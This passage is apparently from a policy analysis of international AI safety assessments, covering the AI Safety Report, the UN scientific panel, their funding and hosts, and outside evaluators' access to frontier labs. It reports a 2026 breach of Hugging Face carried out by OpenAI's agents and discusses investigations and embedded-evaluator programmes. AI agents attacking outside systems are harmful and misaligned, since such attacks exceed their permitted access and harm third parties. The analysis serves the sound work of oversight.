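Both efforts would fail for lack of evidence. They could still cover published research, older models and models from other countries, but they would have little information about the most worrying systems. The Arctic programme has a similar problem without Siberian stations. The AI reports would probably be biased towards weaker models, so they would tend to understate what the technology can do.

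### Without Britain

A British exit would do the AI Safety Report more immediate harm than the American exit did, because Britain provides the funding and most of the secretariat. The contact address in the second edition belongs to the British science ministry.

If Britain left just after an edition came out, the five staff at Mila in Montreal could probably keep a smaller report going with Canadian or private money. If it left two months before publication, the edition in progress might never appear. A new host could still build on the second edition, because Bengio and colleagues published it under an open licence, although the British government owns the copyright. The UN panel would lose far less, since Britain doesn't run it.

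Researchers whom Oxford University and the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, brought together in 2024 have already compared possible new hosts. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, gave these ratings:

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust in disputes | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
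| OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network's "strong" rating for robustness now looks too high. Pouget and colleagues thought serious disputes unlikely because its members were few, friendly and technical. The American member now answers to a government that won't back the report. The OECD generally decides by consensus, so the United States could block the project there.

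The International Science Council is a better answer to the problem of a state leaving. It is a non-governmental organisation that brings together scientific bodies, much as IIASA did, so a government has no seat to give up. Its weakness is that its funding often comes project by project. It would probably be best for the council to host the report, several governments to fund it, and the British institute to lend technical staff.

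### Without China

China's departure would barely affect the writing of the AI Safety Report, which has few Chinese experts and no Chinese company among its reviewers. The report would also lose less evidence than if the United States left, because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can test these models without the company's permission. Outsiders would still know little about how the companies trained them or what went wrong in the process.

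The UN panel has more to lose, because China has supported it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, has relayed the panel's warnings. Its *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. If China left too, neither of the two countries that dominate AI computing power would support the panel, and developing countries that follow China's lead might take it less seriously.

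If China left, that would remove one American objection, which is about the influence of authoritarian regimes. The United States probably still wouldn't return, because its administration rejects global governance of AI in general.

### What outsiders can see in late 2026

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without asking an oil company. To study an unreleased AI model, researchers need its developer's permission.

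Companies granted more of that permission in 2026. From mid-February to mid-March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer.

The breach of Hugging Face in July shows why such access matters and how limited it still is. According to Fortune (2026), the main attack by OpenAI's agents began on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, so a law or contract requiring it to hand over everything it knew would have produced nothing useful before then.

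OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside its remit. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 (METR, 2026). That is about a fifth of the guessed annual cost of the AI Safety Report's whole secretariat, so gathering evidence on AI can be expensive even though writing it up is cheap.

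OpenAI also chose the period that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. METR may not have missed anything important, but an investigator should not have to take the company's word for when an incident started. For future incidents, METR wants to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder.

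After the Hugging Face breach, developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the breach, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic was the first to promise access to independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had begun giving a METR team such access by mid-October, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

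OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire taking part. The terms are more restrictive than Altman's pledge suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

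This access does not formally depend on governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. But he also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies made to President Trump in late September, including one to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also mentioned signing the accord when it announced METR's access.

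Anthropic and Altman made their pledges before the accord, so competition and embarrassment probably did more than Washington to start the programmes. The accord may now help keep them going, even though the White House refuses to support either international assessment. But the accord is voluntary, so the companies could shorten the visits or end them.

Bengio's writers and the UN panel don't have comparable access, so they depend on what the evaluators publish. Bengio's writers have at least one personal link to the evaluators, since Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research helped write the second edition. But confidentiality rules will presumably stop evaluators from sharing what they can't publish.

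### Choices that would make the reports sturdier

A reserve covering two years of the AI Safety Report's office costs would be under £3 million, going by the earlier guess. Together with multi-year pledges from several governments, it would protect the report if Britain withdrew its support. Donors to the climate panel paid every instalment of the pledges they made in 2018. But a shared fund needs rules about who may spend it, and governments that pay may want a vote. The climate panel nearly had to stop work in December even though it had almost CHF 10 million in its account. A reserve would therefore be useful only if the chair could draw on it when governments disagree.

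Sharing a secretariat between countries protects a report from a withdrawal only if each part of the secretariat can run the whole process for a while. The climate panel's office for the report on cutting emissions had two host countries, yet it lost nine-tenths of its staff when NASA pulled out. The AI Safety Report also shares its secretariat between countries, and Mila may be able to run the whole process for a while. A third host in Asia would make the report less Western and spread the risk further, but it would also slow decisions. Singapore is a plausible candidate, since its minister Josephine Teo joined a discussion of the report in February, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

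Open calls for authors prevent a hostile government from keeping its scientists out simply by nominating nobody. They also reach people the organisers don't know, which would help a report with almost no writers from the global south. But sorting thousands of applications takes months, and the UN's call still led to American complaints about secrecy. As a compromise, the organisers of the AI Safety Report could fill perhaps a third of its writing places this way and publish their reasons for each choice. Bengio could still recruit specialists quickly when the technology changes.

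Written agreements with frontier developers would do the most to protect the evidence. Without them, a company could stop sharing information from one year to the next. The main objection is that the company would write most of the terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole, but an open-ended delay could keep a finding out of a yearly report. Authors who sign confidentiality clauses might also be unable to mention a danger they know about.

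Pouget and colleagues suggested trusted intermediaries that would collect company data and remove sensitive details before passing it on. Evaluators such as METR now do part of this job, so the agreements should probably be with them. Three terms matter most: the investigator sets the period under review, publication can't be delayed past a fixed date, and the evaluator may say publicly what it could not see. Apollo Research already has the last of these rights at OpenAI. Even good terms don't guarantee useful findings, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

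Publishing reports without requiring governments to approve the text has the best record of these choices. It explains why the United States could not stop either AI effort. The drawback is that no government has to support the findings. One remedy is to let governments acknowledge a report after publication without negotiating its wording. The UN's committee on atomic radiation works this way. Governments supply data and comment on drafts, the scientists publish, and the General Assembly then passes a resolution acknowledging the report.

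Pouget and colleagues thought the radiation committee's model suited AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and AI has far more to do with money and security. Since then, governments have failed to agree on the GEO-7 summary and the climate panel's timetable, which makes the committee's procedure look better. One state also could not block a resolution in the Assembly, which can adopt one by majority vote, as it did with the AI panel's members.

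### The two tracks proposed in 2024

Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could produce an AI assessment that was fast, rigorous and inclusive, so they proposed two. The UN would publish broad reports every few years, with governments closely involved in the writing, as at the IPCC. Another organisation would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced AI, and independent scientists would control the text. The two would share experts and findings, but neither would have to wait for the other.

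The AI Safety Report largely matches what proponents of an independent assessment hoped for. It comes out yearly, Bengio's team controls the text, and its scope has narrowed to risks from frontier AI. It still lacks the permanent home and long-term funding that they considered essential.

The UN track turned out almost the opposite. Governments created a panel of independent scientists with no plenary and told it to report every year. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a panel might say too little about AI's risks and fail to win governments' commitment. The first concern looks mistaken so far, since the panel's first brief dealt with loss of control and came out two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. But the panel may still fail to win commitment, because no government has had to agree to anything it wrote.

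They also imagined that Britain and the United States might complain that a broad report paid too little attention to risk, but in 2026 the United States complained of too much. They thought an independent report needed, at a minimum, the membership of the countries most involved in advanced AI. The second edition appeared without the most important of these countries, so a report can be written without them all, though their membership may be necessary for it to influence one of them.

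Two tracks are still worth having, but now mainly as insurance, since the two bodies no longer divide the work into fast and slow and their subjects overlap. The UN panel would carry on if Britain dropped the AI Safety Report, and Bengio's team would carry on if the General Assembly ended the panel. If governments will pay for only one, Pouget and colleagues thought a scientific report run by the UN would be the most workable choice, and the panel's first year supports that view.

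### One scientist at the head of both

Having both the AI Safety Report and the UN panel gives less protection than it appears to, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Mila also supplies staff to the report and contributors to the panel. If Bengio fell ill or lost the confidence of governments, both efforts would be in trouble at once.

Shared leadership can also make two reports look like independent confirmation when they are not. Suppose each report has a 20 percent chance of overlooking an important risk. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 4 percent chance that both will overlook it. If the same people make the same mistakes in both, the chance is 20 percent. The true chance must be somewhere in between, since most of the authors are different.

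Bengio's advocacy also gives governments that dislike it an excuse to dismiss both reports, though he may well be right and scientists are entitled to opinions. Two days after the UN panel published its brief, which made no recommendations, he told governments in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies offered "no convincing technical solutions". Critics already mix his own writing with the panel's. In their attack on the brief's language, Tucker and colleagues link to a post on his website as an example of treating software as if it could lie.

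The argument for having one person lead both efforts is that it keeps them consistent. A UN-backed report and a British-backed report that defined the same risk differently would give governments little help, and the shared knowledge surely helped the UN panel write its first report in under three months. Pouget and colleagues recommended overlapping experts and staff for much the same reason. Bengio's power at the UN is also limited, because he has a co-chair and 38 other colleagues who can record a disagreement.

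Shared experts would preserve most of that consistency even without the same person in charge. The AI Safety Report is the better place to change the leadership, because its chair has the final say over the text. Bengio could appoint a co-chair for the third edition and later hand over the post. Ideally, the co-chair would be from outside North America and Britain and more sceptical about catastrophic risk.

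### Decisions made in American companies

Suppose the next AI Safety Report concludes that a common training method makes agents dangerously hard to control. Most of the people who could abandon the method work for a few American companies, and the US government has the most legal power over those companies. If the government ignores the report, they can keep using the method. US states could pass their own laws, but the federal government may challenge them in court. Other countries can complain, but they don't decide what a company in California trains.

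The events of 2026 support this pessimistic view. OpenAI gave assessors access after a security breach, a promise by a rival and an agreement with the White House. It cited neither international report when it explained the decision. A government that had taken part in the assessment might have used the findings to set conditions for the companies. Without that government, the reports can only inform people who lack the power to act.

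AI safety reports could remain useful without United States support, partly because American companies sell to the rest of the world. The European Union can set rules for models on its market, and other governments can refuse to buy systems that don't meet a standard. To do this, they need a common account of the risks, preferably one that the companies did not write. American states need one too, and can read the reports whatever the federal government's view of them. Developers also find the AI Safety Report worth reviewing.

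The report can also influence Washington through the people involved in it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, informally reviewed the second edition and has testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI. A report can matter even without formal backing from its users. Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review of 2006, a British study of the economics of climate change that the UN took up because it was good and timely.

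The pessimists are probably right about urgent decisions inside the companies, where a yearly report would often come too late even with American support. The reply to them is stronger for laws, purchasing rules and technical standards, which take longer and which other governments control. Its weakest support is the companies' involvement, because reviewing a draft takes little effort and commits them to nothing. The reply so far rests on what other governments could do with the reports, and it would be much stronger if a regulator or an American state cited one of them as a reason for adopting a rule.
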